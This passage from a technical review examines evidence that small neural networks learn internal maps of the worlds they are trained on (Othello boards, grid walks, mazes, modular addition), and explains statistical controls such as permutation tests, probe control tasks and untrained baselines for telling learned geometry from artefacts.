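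The mine/theirs result has held up in other studies. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), linear probes on each of the last three layers of an eight-layer network correctly classified more than 99% of squares in 1,000 new games.

Both original teams also used patching to test whether the network uses this record. They changed the vector so that the probe would decode a different state for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues changed the vector in many small steps, following the gradient of their nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of a probe direction. The table gives the average number of errors per board, counting illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves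 it missed.

| Change to the record | Errors without the change | Errors with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a disc, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Colour of a disc, linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc, linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is better evidence than the patching in the Sudoku study. The altered vector led the network to almost exactly the moves that would be legal on a specific different board, rather than only stopping it from making its original choice. The board in the second row could not have appeared in training.

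The network's record of the board doesn't explain every prediction, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it had the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. The neurons described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) might suggest that the network works by many local rules, but whether it does is a separate question from whether it has a record of the board.

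### The layout of the squares

A network can record the contents of each square without representing which squares are next to each other. The linear probe consists of separate classifiers for the 64 squares, and the researcher decides which classifier belongs to which square. The probe could therefore still reach 99.6% accuracy if the network stored the contents of neighbouring squares along unrelated directions.

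Othello's rules depend on the layout of the board, because discs change colour along lines of adjoining squares. Sudoku's rules, by contrast, stay the same if rows within a band are reordered. Only four relabellings of Othello's squares preserve both the lines and the starting position: leaving the board alone, turning it by 180 degrees, and reflecting it across either diagonal. A network that tracks the colour changes must have learned which squares form lines, but it could store this in the weights that update its record of the board rather than in the arrangement of its vectors.

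In an appendix, Li and colleagues treated each square's classifier as a vector and plotted all 64 with PCA, joining neighbouring squares with lines. The plots for the trained networks showed a rough grid, but the plot for an untrained network also showed "a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid".

This is probably because the probes are trained on real boards, where neighbouring squares tend to be empty or filled together. The classifiers for neighbouring squares therefore have to give similar answers, and may end up with similar vectors whichever network they read. So some of the grid in such a picture comes from the labels the researcher supplies. The network's own contribution is the difference between the pictures for the trained and untrained networks, which Li and colleagues judged by eye.

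*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) measures that difference. For each square and state, its probes build a direction by combining one vector for the square with another for the state, which gives every square a single embedding. In Othello-GPT, a square's nearest embeddings belonged to its neighbours on the board much more often than in either of two baselines, and distances between embeddings matched the gaps between rows and columns more closely. One baseline, which used random codes, still showed some of this structure, so the probe's design and the statistics of Othello boards produce part of the map but apparently not all of it. These results support the claim that neighbours have similar vectors and, to some extent, the claim that larger distances match too.

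Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, go further and conclude that language models "induce the Othello board layout". They trained seven models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. All had error rates below 0.1% when trained on the full set of random games. They then fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. The vectors matched closely after mapping, even when the map was fitted without information about which vectors corresponded.

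Yuan and Søgaard show that different models arrive at similar representations, but not that these representations resemble a board. The final layer leads directly to the output, and accurate models trained on random legal moves must give almost the same probabilities for the same position. Their final vectors would therefore have much in common even if none of the models had arranged the squares in any order. Yuan and Søgaard also present projections of the models' predicted moves as evidence of spatial structure. These are more relevant, but they are illustrations and don't measure how well distances match across the whole board.

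### Walks on a fixed grid

Othello is too complicated for anyone to write down the ideal vector for each position. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a task where this is possible. A walker starts at (0, 0) on an unlimited grid and takes exactly 20 steps, each to the left, right, up or down. The researchers picked walks at random from all those that meet certain constraints, and trained networks to predict each step from up to seven earlier ones. The four directions are the only tokens, so the networks never receive a position. The grid is always the same, but the constraints differ:

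- In the loop version, the walk must end where it began.
- In the two-endpoint version, it must end at (4, 0) or (−4, 0), with equal probability.
- In the obstacle version, it must end where it began without touching (1, 0), (−1, 0), (3, 0) or (−3, 0).

Suppose a walker in the loop version has gone right, right, up and right. It is at (3, 1) and has 16 steps left. The calculation is easiest with the diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, because every step changes each by 1. A step to the right raises both, a step to the left lowers both, a step up raises u and lowers v, and a step down does the reverse.

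Here u is 4, so 6 of the remaining steps must raise it and 10 must lower it to bring it back to zero. Since v is 2, 7 steps must raise it and 9 must lower it. The two are independent, which gives the probabilities of the next step:

| Next step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6/16 × 7/16 | 16% |
| Left | 10/16 × 9/16 | 35% |
| Up | 6/16 × 9/16 | 21% |
| Down | 10/16 × 7/16 | 27% |

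The same four steps in any other order lead to the same prediction. The prediction depends only on the walker's position and the time, as it does in the other two versions. There are 21,844 possible sequences of one to seven steps, but without obstacles they lead to only 203 combinations of position and time.

A network could represent these situations in at least two ways. It could encode the state of the world, for which the researchers use the coordinates

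z = [x/t, y/t, log t],

where t is the number of steps so far. Or it could encode only what it needs for the next prediction. Four probabilities that add up to 1 can be written with three numbers, which the researchers call the effective field, q = (q_u, q_v, q_uv). They define it by

log P(step) = c − q_u Δu − q_v Δv − q_uv Δu Δv,

where Δu and Δv are the changes in u and v, either +1 or −1, and c is the same for all four steps.

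In the loop version, q_uv is zero because u and v are independent, and q_u is artanh(u/τ), where τ is the number of steps left. For the walker at (3, 1), q_u is artanh(4/16), or about 0.26. With two endpoints, q_uv is also needed because u and v are no longer independent. Both are more likely to rise if the walk is heading for (4, 0), and both are more likely to fall if it is heading for (−4, 0).

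The effective field contains less information than the position and time. A walker back at the start is equally likely to go in any direction after two steps or after six, so q is the same in both cases. The researchers placed the obstacles to create another such case. At (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), obstacles block the way left and right, and the walker is equally likely to go up or down. These three positions have the same q but different futures, since only one is the endpoint. A network whose vectors encoded only the next prediction could give all three the same vector.

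### What the transformers build

The researchers trained 36 transformers with one or two layers, 12 for each version of the task. All came within 0.02% of the lowest possible error. They then examined the first layer's residual stream after attention and again after the MLP, a small network that processes each position's vector separately.

The table shows how well a linear probe recovered z for combinations of position and time that the researchers withheld from it. The score is R², the share of the variation in z that the probe explains. Each range covers 12 transformers.

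| Version | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Two endpoints | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Obstacles | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.08 to 0.75 |

A probe can succeed even if the coordinates account for little of the vector. The researchers therefore also did the reverse and predicted the whole vector, which has dozens of numbers, from the three coordinates. In the networks they examined most closely, the coordinates explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in the vectors after attention, so the map is a major part of what those vectors encode.

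The vectors after attention were also similar across the three versions. The team compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two networks arrange the same situations in the same way, apart from rotation and overall size. Networks trained on different versions mostly scored 0.95 to 0.97, as high as the scores between networks trained on the same version. One-layer networks trained on the obstacle version had the lowest scores, which were at least 0.72. Similarity fell sharply after the MLP, for example from 0.82 to 0.43 between the loop version and the one-layer obstacle networks.

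By the final layer, the vectors had become close to q. This is almost unavoidable, because the network calculates its scores for the four steps linearly from them, and q is a linear function of those scores. The more informative result is that the networks first formed a map containing more than the prediction required. In the obstacle version, this map separated the three positions that share a q.

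The weights show how the map forms. The attention head gives nearly equal weight to all the steps so far. Each step contributes a vector for its direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down. Attention weights add up to 1, so the head averages these vectors. For right, right, up and right, the average is three quarters of the "right" vector plus one quarter of the "up" vector, which encodes x/t = 3/4 and y/t = 1/4. Each step also contributes a vector for its position in the sequence. The average of these depends only on t, and log t approximates it well. The MLP then turns these three coordinates into a prediction for the particular version of the task.

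Averaging discards the order of the steps, which is by far the largest source of irrelevant variation. Merging the few positions that have the same next-step probabilities would take extra work without improving the prediction. In a one-layer transformer, merging them wouldn't harm later predictions either, since those are computed from the original steps rather than from this vector. The extra information that distinguishes these positions therefore seems to be a by-product of a simple calculation, not something the network needs later.

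The study doesn't report a patching experiment, but one is less necessary in a one-layer network. The MLP and the output layer receive only the vector that results from attention, and the coordinates account for nearly all of that vector. The small remainder could still affect some predictions.

The networks also formed this map without weight decay, which Hwang and Park consider important for simple geometric shapes. The networks did not need to generalise to do well on the test. The researchers trained each network on about 179 million short sequences, although only 65,536 eight-step sequences are possible, and calculated the validation error over all of them. A network that had memorised the right probabilities for each sequence would have scored just as well. Whether the map would help on longer walks remains untested.

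### The same task in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one step at a time and updates a running vector. The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same three versions, using LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler design. Most matched the transformers' accuracy, and even the worst, a very small network trained on the obstacle version, was within 0.3% of the lowest possible error. Linear probes could recover both z and q from the running vectors.

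In the reverse fit, however, the coordinates in z explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in the recurrent networks' vectors, compared with 86% to 99% in the transformers after attention. The effective field explained 91% in the loop version, but 43% with two endpoints and 13% with obstacles. The recurrent networks contain the map along with much other information. Recurrent networks of all sizes and types closely resembled one another, but their similarity to the transformers was only about 0.5 to 0.7 in the first two versions and lower with obstacles.

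This is surprising because a recurrent network needs the map more than a one-layer transformer does. It can't go back to earlier steps, so if it merged (0, 0) and (2, 0) because they have the same next-step probabilities, it would lose the walker's position and make worse predictions later. But its running vector must both preserve the information needed for later predictions and produce the current one. In a transformer, attention collects the evidence and the MLP turns it into a prediction, so the activations between them represent little besides the coordinates.

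The comparison may favour the transformers somewhat, because averaging produces the coordinates x/t and y/t, while a network that adds up steps one by one might more naturally store x, y and t. But the choice of coordinates can account for only part of the gap. If the 203 combinations of position and time count equally, z explains about 90% of the variation in x and in y, and slightly more of the variation in t, so a network that stored only x, y and t would still score about 90% on the reverse fit.

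### Mazes

A network might represent the fixed grid of cells in a maze, the passages that are open in that particular maze, or both. The grid corresponds roughly to the layout of an Othello board, and the open passages to the board's current state.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. They could reconstruct an entire maze with a linear probe on the residual stream of a single token. They also found spatial structure in the embeddings of individual tokens.

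The input makes both results less surprising. These networks receive a maze as a list of connections, such as one between cells (4, 4) and (4, 5). The list already specifies the open passages, so the network has to gather them in one place but not infer them. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, such a map might not count as learned. The coordinates in a cell's name are only a label to the network, but the connections always join neighbouring cells, so the training data as a whole show which cells are adjacent. The spatial structure of the embeddings is therefore closer to the geometry of memorised graphs than to that of the grid puzzles, whose examples never list neighbours explicitly.

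Later work looked for the individual components of the map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's vectors into many features, only a few of them active at a time, and found features that encode single connections. In one of the models, each connection was encoded by a feature specific to it together with another that was active for every connection. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), which reviews the maze studies, also mentions "adjacency heads", attention heads that follow the layout of the maze. We learn more from this work about how a transformer stores and uses a map than about whether it can discover one.

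In *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation*, Manir and Oates (2025) trained a graph network to mark the cells on the shortest path through a 10 by 10 maze. Distances between the cells' vectors in the first layer had a correlation of 0.904 with distances in the maze. Manir and Oates conclude that the network reconstructed a map "without explicit supervision on coordinates".

But the network received the coordinates as input. The procedure in the appendix gives each cell five numbers: its x, its y, the number of blocked passages, and the number of its connections before and after blocking. The network also received the maze's connections as the links of its graph.

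A high correlation is then almost inevitable. The first layer roughly averages each cell's numbers with those of its neighbours and then applies a matrix of weights. In a maze with no blocked passages, averaging a cell's coordinates with those of its four neighbours leaves them unchanged, except at the edge, and the other three numbers hardly vary. Even with random weights, the resulting vectors would largely preserve the positions, so a comparison with an untrained network would be essential.

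One of Manir and Oates's own experiments supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the five input numbers with random noise but kept the connections, the average correlation fell from about 0.86 to what they report as "around 0.05", though the values for the three mazes were slightly negative. They interpret the drop as a collapse of the network's internal map, but one would also expect it if the map had come from the input. The experiment doesn't show that a network could never work out a grid from connections alone, because the first layer combines information only from immediate neighbours, which is too little to place a cell on the whole grid.

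In another experiment, a network trained on 8 by 8 mazes had correlations of 0.946 to 0.962 on larger mazes. Its training also rewarded vectors whose distances matched the grid, so the network was given the geometry as both an input and a training target. None of these correlations is evidence that a network discovers the geometry of a maze by solving it.

### The world, the prediction and the architecture

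When the input didn't supply the map, the networks represented more of the world than the next prediction required. Othello-GPT represents the whole board, including discs whose colour doesn't affect which moves are currently legal. The transformers in the grid-walker study distinguished positions even when their next-step probabilities were identical.

The form of these representations still depends on the task. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Similarly, the Sudoku network organises digits by the units to which the rules apply. The grid walkers' coordinates leave out the order of past steps, which does not affect later steps. Each network omits or rearranges details that a person watching the game would consider part of the world.

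Architecture also strongly affects the form of the map. Transformers and recurrent networks that were almost equally accurate on the same walks arranged the same information differently, so the task alone can't determine the geometry. The transformers' coordinates are x/t and y/t because attention takes averages, and a researcher who looked only for x and y would have found a blurrier map. No similar comparison is available for Othello, where nearly all the evidence comes from transformers.

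## How can a learned geometry be told from coincidence or an artefact of analysis?

The maze correlation of 0.904 that Manir and Oates reported is far too high to be a coincidence. It still isn't evidence of discovery, because their network received the coordinates of every cell. There are at least five ways to get a picture or a score that suggests a learned map when the network has not worked out the geometry from the rules:

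- **Chance.** Some pattern may turn up by luck among hundreds of vectors.
- **Projection.** PCA or UMAP may draw a shape that says little about the vectors.
- **The probe.** A flexible probe may learn the layout from its own training labels.
- **Input or design.** The network's input or architecture may already contain the structure.
- **Co-occurrence.** The vectors may really be arranged like the grid, but only because nearby positions tend to appear in the same puzzles.

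Each of these needs its own null model, a comparison case that lacks the claimed structure but is otherwise as similar as possible.

### Chance

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. Each position on a 20 by 20 grid has 3.8 neighbours on average. If the embeddings had nothing to do with the grid, the most similar embedding to a given one would be equally likely to belong to any of the other 399 positions. It would belong to a grid neighbour with probability 3.8/399, or about 1%, so we would expect about four such matches across all 400 positions. Even 20 would be hard to explain by chance, and if the regular mesh in the UMAP plots reflects the vectors themselves, the real number should be several hundred.

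The hits are not independent, because if position 46's vector is the nearest to position 45's, the reverse is also quite likely. A permutation test accounts for this. It keeps the 400 vectors fixed, shuffles their position labels and recounts the hits, 9,999 times. If k of the shuffles produce at least as many hits as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/10,000. Shuffling preserves any clusters or unusually long vectors and changes only which vector is paired with which position.

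The Mantel test applies the same idea to the claim that distances match overall. It correlates the table of distances on the grid with the table of distances between vectors, then shuffles the positions in one table, moving each row together with its column. Shuffling the distances individually would be wrong, because the 79,800 distances come from only 400 positions, and moving a single vector changes 399 of them.

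It is easy to mistake coincidence or an artefact of analysis for a learned geometry. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) trained a small network on the views of an agent that moved at random through a simulated room. The network compresses each view into a vector of 32 numbers and predicts the vector for the next step. Fang sampled 500 states of the agent and tested whether states with the same direction, or with nearby positions, had similar vectors. The 500 states make 124,750 pairs, and the paper reports p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for every correlation, even one of 0.035.

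That would be right if the pairs were independent. With 500 independent observations, a correlation of 0.035 would have a p-value of about 0.4. The correct value lies somewhere between these extremes, and a permutation test would find it. There may be even less independent information than 500 states suggest, since the room has only 36 free cells and the agent can face four ways, which allows 144 different states. (The paper describes the room as 19 by 19, but the standard environment it names is 8 by 8 including walls.)

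Fang warns against mistaking small p-values for large effects. An untrained version of the network had a correlation of 0.029, which would also be overwhelmingly significant under the same formula. Ruling out chance therefore doesn't show that training produced the structure.

Procrustes alignment compares the vectors and the grid more directly than linear regression does, by rotating, mirroring and rescaling one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. Le Roux and colleagues used it to compare their reconstructed pixel layout with the true one. The alignment can't stretch some directions more than others, which leaves little room for overfitting. With random 128-dimensional embeddings, it would explain about 0.5% of the variation in the grid coordinates, while linear regression would explain about a third.

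Procrustes is also a stricter test than regression. If a perfect grid accounted for only 30% of the variation among the vectors, a linear probe could still recover the coordinates perfectly, but the Procrustes alignment would explain only that 30%.

### Shapes that come from the projection

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between two members by how often they voted differently, and compressed the larger distances because they are less reliable. They then used multidimensional scaling, a method that places points so that the distances between them match a given table. Each party formed a horseshoe-shaped curve.

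To explain the shape, they assumed that the members of a party lie on a straight line from left to right. The method would reproduce that line if every distance were exact, but it bends the line when only the short distances are accurate. The order of the members along the curve is therefore informative, but the bend doesn't mean that the two ends of a party have something in common.

PCA can also turn disorder into a neat curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied it to a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They proved that, for a long walk in enough dimensions, the walk's coordinate on the k-th component follows a cosine,

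cos(πkt/n),

where t is the current step and n the total number of steps. The k-th component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variation, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first two components is a parabola. The walk seems to set off in one direction, turn around at the halfway point and come back along the other side, although every step was random and nothing special happened halfway.

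The two examples are closely related. In 10,000 dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The steps from one member's vector of votes to the next along the political line are also perpendicular, because each step changes different votes. In both cases, the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, and PCA produces the same waves.

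Shinn (2023) showed that PCA can produce waves of this kind from smooth data in general, even if nothing in the data oscillates. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that such methods pick out particular statistical features, which may not match the most intuitive explanation of a picture.

Something similar could happen with a grid. Suppose each of the 128 numbers in an embedding varies smoothly but randomly across the board, independently of the others. Neighbouring positions then have similar vectors, but the network has learned nothing else about the layout. If the numbers vary slowly enough, the leading components will still be roughly a half-wave across the columns and another across the rows, and the plot will show a curved sheet with the positions in order.

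A sheet in a PCA plot is good evidence that neighbours in the domain have similar vectors, but weak evidence that larger distances match too. Smooth random surfaces are a better null model than shuffled labels for testing the second claim. The bend in the sheet is real, since a linear projection can't bend anything, but many smooth arrangements in a high-dimensional space would also have one. The cup shape in the grid puzzles may be useful to the output layer, but curvature alone doesn't show this.

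UMAP has the opposite problem, because it flattens surfaces that are curved. Mojžíšek and colleagues used it when scoring the figures that form during solving, and several of their nine measures have high chance levels. Their measure of whether two segments are parallel, for example, is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 for parallel segments, but it averages 2/π, or about 0.64, for two random directions in a plane. One of the midpoint measures is the best score obtained by treating each of the three points as the midpoint, which also raises the score of random points.

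The study shows how the scores change from round to round, but doesn't compare them with chance. One could calculate a chance level by applying the same measures to points picked at random from the same projection.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe's training labels contain the structure the researcher is looking for. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo. In the control task, they gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. These tags have no pattern for ELMo to have learned, so a probe can only memorise each word's tag.

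They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe can memorise nearly as well as it can find parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

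Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe even if that layer doesn't represent grammar any better.

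*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be too simple for a fair comparison, because a word's real part of speech can depend on the sentence, while its random tag never does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether the probe alone explains success on random tags, since vectors that identify words clearly make any list of tags easier to memorise.

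For a grid, the control task would be to assign each position a random row and column and train the probe to predict them. The probe could only guess these random labels for positions it never saw in training. Withholding positions from the probe therefore serves much the same purpose as a control task, and is simpler. Withholding puzzles isn't enough if the same positions appear in both the training and test sets. Fang split the samples at random, so nearly all of the 144 possible states must occur in both.

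Sudoku needs a different control, because the properties that Kniazev and Fijalkow probed depend on the whole board. One could train probes to detect whether a digit is present in a random group of nine cells scattered over the board. If these probes scored 100%, as the probes for real rows did, the result for rows would not be evidence that the network organises the board by row. Probes for single cells reached only about 80%, so probes for scattered groups would probably score lower than those for rows, but the study doesn't include this test.

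### What an untrained network can do

The other standard comparison keeps the original labels, which a control task changes, and replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. Hewitt and Liang also ran this test, passing ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on that network's output predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than one percentage point below a probe on ELMo's first layer.

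In Fang's study, a linear probe identified which of four directions the agent was facing with an accuracy of 0.647 after training, compared with 0.547 for a randomly initialised encoder and 0.25 for guessing. About three quarters of the above-chance accuracy was therefore available without training, presumably because the view of the walls contains clues that random filters preserve. Comparing the trained encoder only with chance would have been quite misleading about how much it had learned.

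The gain of ten points is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a t-value of 3.5 with p < 0.01, based on three training runs. If there were also three untrained encoders, the p-value would be about 0.025. For position, the correlation between similarity on the grid and similarity of the vectors rose from 0.029 without training to 0.144 with it, which is a large relative gain but still weak. In the run that the paper shows in detail, a probe for the agent's vertical position also improved, with R² rising from 0.19 early in training to 0.40 at the end, but the paper gives no score for an untrained encoder for this probe.

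In the grid puzzles, the table begins as random numbers, which serve as an untrained baseline. Comparison with this baseline shows that the grid formed during training, but not whether the rules, the training data's statistics or the network's design was responsible.

An untrained baseline would be more informative for Sudoku. With random weights, a transformer's attention roughly averages the embeddings of the clues. The vectors have 576 dimensions and a typical puzzle has only about 25 clues, so a rough calculation suggests that a linear probe could read the digit in well over 80% of filled cells from this average. The probe would do worse on whole rows, where it has to add up uncertain readings of nine cells. If so, training makes individual cells harder to read and rows, columns and boxes easier. That reversal would support Kniazev and Fijalkow's conclusion much more strongly than the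 trained network's scores alone.

### The dispute over grid cells

Design choices can also produce patterns that untrained networks lack. A well-known dispute concerns grid cells, neurons in the brains of mammals that fire when the animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. (They are unrelated to the square grids of the puzzles.) In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to keep track of its location from its speed and turns. Some of its units developed hexagonal patterns, which seemed to suggest that such patterns are a natural solution to navigation.

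Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings on tasks of this kind. Most learned to track their location, but few developed hexagonal patterns. Whether the patterns appeared depended largely on how the researchers encoded location in the training targets. These targets were the activities of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one area of the floor, and the exact shape of that response mattered a great deal.

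Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that existing theory already predicted which targets would lead to hexagons. The two positions are largely compatible. If the theory is right, the patterns are reproducible, but they result from the combination of task, targets and constraints, not from learning to navigate alone.

The targets also supplied some geometry, because place cells for nearby locations respond to overlapping areas. The answers to the grid puzzles have no such overlap, but other design choices in that experiment could matter, especially the use of one table for both inputs and outputs. Training a network with two separate tables would show whether each forms a grid. Repeating the experiment with different weight decay and dropout settings would show how much the result depends on them.

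### Nearness without the rules

The most serious open question about the grid puzzles is whether the rules produced the grid. Every figure has to fit on the board, so nearby positions occur in the same puzzle more often than distant ones, and this co-occurrence alone can produce a geometry.

The training set has enough data for this. Its 270,000 puzzles average 8.7 points each, so they contain about 9 million pairs of points, or more than 100 for each of the 79,800 possible pairs of positions. Without training the puzzle network, one could count these pairs, calculate the embeddings that a simple co-occurrence model would learn from them, and compare those embeddings with the grid. If they already matched it well, a grid in the trained table would not be evidence that the network had learned it from the rules.

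The timing weakly favours co-occurrence. Two components of the embedding table already stand out after 10 epochs, but the network with a random start needed almost 50 epochs to reach 90% accuracy. The sheet may therefore begin to form before the network can apply the rules reliably. Hwang and Park describe the reverse order, in which the orderly shape comes last. However, the network may have learned much of the rules by epoch 10, and the two components may not be the rows and columns.

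Training only on figures whose points are far apart is not a sufficient control. Neighbours would never occur in the same puzzle, but they would still have most of the same partners. If every pair of points had to be at least ten columns apart, a position in column 0 could occur with columns 10 to 19, and one in column 1 with columns 11 to 19. The nine columns they share could be enough to make their vectors similar.

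A better approach is to make every pair of positions equally common. This is possible on a board whose opposite edges join, so that a step right from the last column leads to the first. For a translation, the generator picks A, B and C independently at random and calculates D = C + B − A. Any two of the four points are then equally likely to occupy any pair of positions. Squares and midpoints can have this property too on a 19 by 19 board, except that points can't coincide. A 20 by 20 board wouldn't work, because the two ends of a midpoint rule would always be an even number of columns and rows apart. Reflections would have to be left out.

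How often two positions occur together then contains no information about the layout, while the rules still hold. But the rules determine the layout less precisely when the board has no edges. Apart from shifts of the whole board, 360 relabellings preserve translations, midpoints and squares. One of them doubles every coordinate, which puts neighbours two steps apart. A researcher would have to look for any of these 360 arrangements, or a mixture of them, not only the familiar one.

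Other controls keep the points close together but disrupt the rules. One could scramble the names of the three rules that have four points, so that a translation might be labelled a reflection or a square and the network could only guess which rule applied. A more drastic version replaces each answer with a random position inside the smallest rectangle that contains the figure, which leaves no rule to learn.

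| Training data | Nearby positions occur together more often | Answers follow the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | Yes | Yes |
| Scrambled rule names | Yes | Partly |
| Random answers within the figure's rectangle | Yes | No |
| Joined edges, all pairs equally common | No | Yes |
| Every point random | No | No |

If co-occurrence is sufficient, a grid should appear in every row with a "yes" in the second column. If the rules are sufficient, it should appear in every row with a "yes" in the third. Both could be true. A grid should never appear in the last row, so finding one there would reveal a fault in the analysis.

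Researchers would need to train several networks from different random starts for each kind of data and score each network, for example by the share of nearest embeddings that belong to grid neighbours. If two kinds of data are compared using three networks each, the probability that all three networks for a given kind outscore all three for the other by chance is 1 in 20. With five networks each, it is 1 in 252.

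Testing one network on many boards can't replace testing several networks. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured a drop of about 25 after patching layer 4, with a standard error of only 0.3, but that error measures the variation among boards in one trained network. It doesn't measure variation between networks, and a second network might represent the board differently.

### Which checks the studies report

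| Study | Checks reported | Important checks missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mojžíšek and colleagues, grid puzzles | Random table before training; training from a finished grid | Numerical test of neighbours or distances; scrambled training data; scores from several runs; patching |
| Kniazev and Fijalkow, Sudoku | Probes tested on new puzzles; patching; disabled heads and neurons, with comparison regions or cells | Untrained network; control labels; second training run; patching along random directions |
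| Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, Othello | Untrained network; patching, including boards that legal play can't reach | Numerical test of the board layout, which a later study added |
| *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* | Probes tested on withheld combinations of position and time; 96 networks; three versions of the task | Patching |
| Manir and Oates, mazes | Random noise in place of the input numbers | Untrained network with the original input |
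| Fang, simulated room | Untrained network; three runs; second, larger room | Permutation test; control labels; probes tested on unseen positions |

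## Does a learned map show how the network solves the task?

Suppose that a learned geometry passes every one of these checks. The conclusion that the network reasons with it still needs three premises:

1. The network computes its answers from the vectors that have this geometry, not from others.
2. The calculation depends on how the vectors are arranged. If the vectors only have to differ from one another, arbitrary codes would do as well.
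3. The calculation is the one that the arrangement suggests to a human observer.

In the grid puzzles, the network's design guarantees the first premise. The network trains faster when it starts from a finished grid, which supports the second. Nobody has tested the third premise, that the network shifts, mirrors and rotates points on its internal grid.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, often arrange the numbers in circles, which suggests that the networks add angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks do add angles, while others use their circles differently.

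On a clock face, the number n is at an angle of 30n degrees. The clock algorithm adds the two angles. For 10 and 3, this gives 300° + 90° = 390°, the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. But the embeddings contain the cosines and sines of the angles, not the angles themselves, so the network has to use

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching formula for the sine. Both formulas multiply a number from one input by a number from the other, which attention makes possible.

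The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two inputs and doubles its angle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, which doubles to 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. The network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t and ordinary neurons can compute absolute values.

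| Inputs | Correct answer | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195°, which doubles to 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15°, which doubles to 30° | 0.26 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 0 |
| 3 and 9 | 12 | None | 0 |

The algorithm fails for opposite numbers, whose midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. The clock algorithm works equally well for every pair. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

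- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on 59 numbers, so no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle. The networks also used several circles that order the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

To tell the algorithms apart, the team compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one with constant attention weights, so its attention could only add the two embeddings. Both had circular embeddings.

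| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | What the pizza algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | Low |
| Similarity between the effects of changing a's vector and b's vector | 99% | 33% | High |

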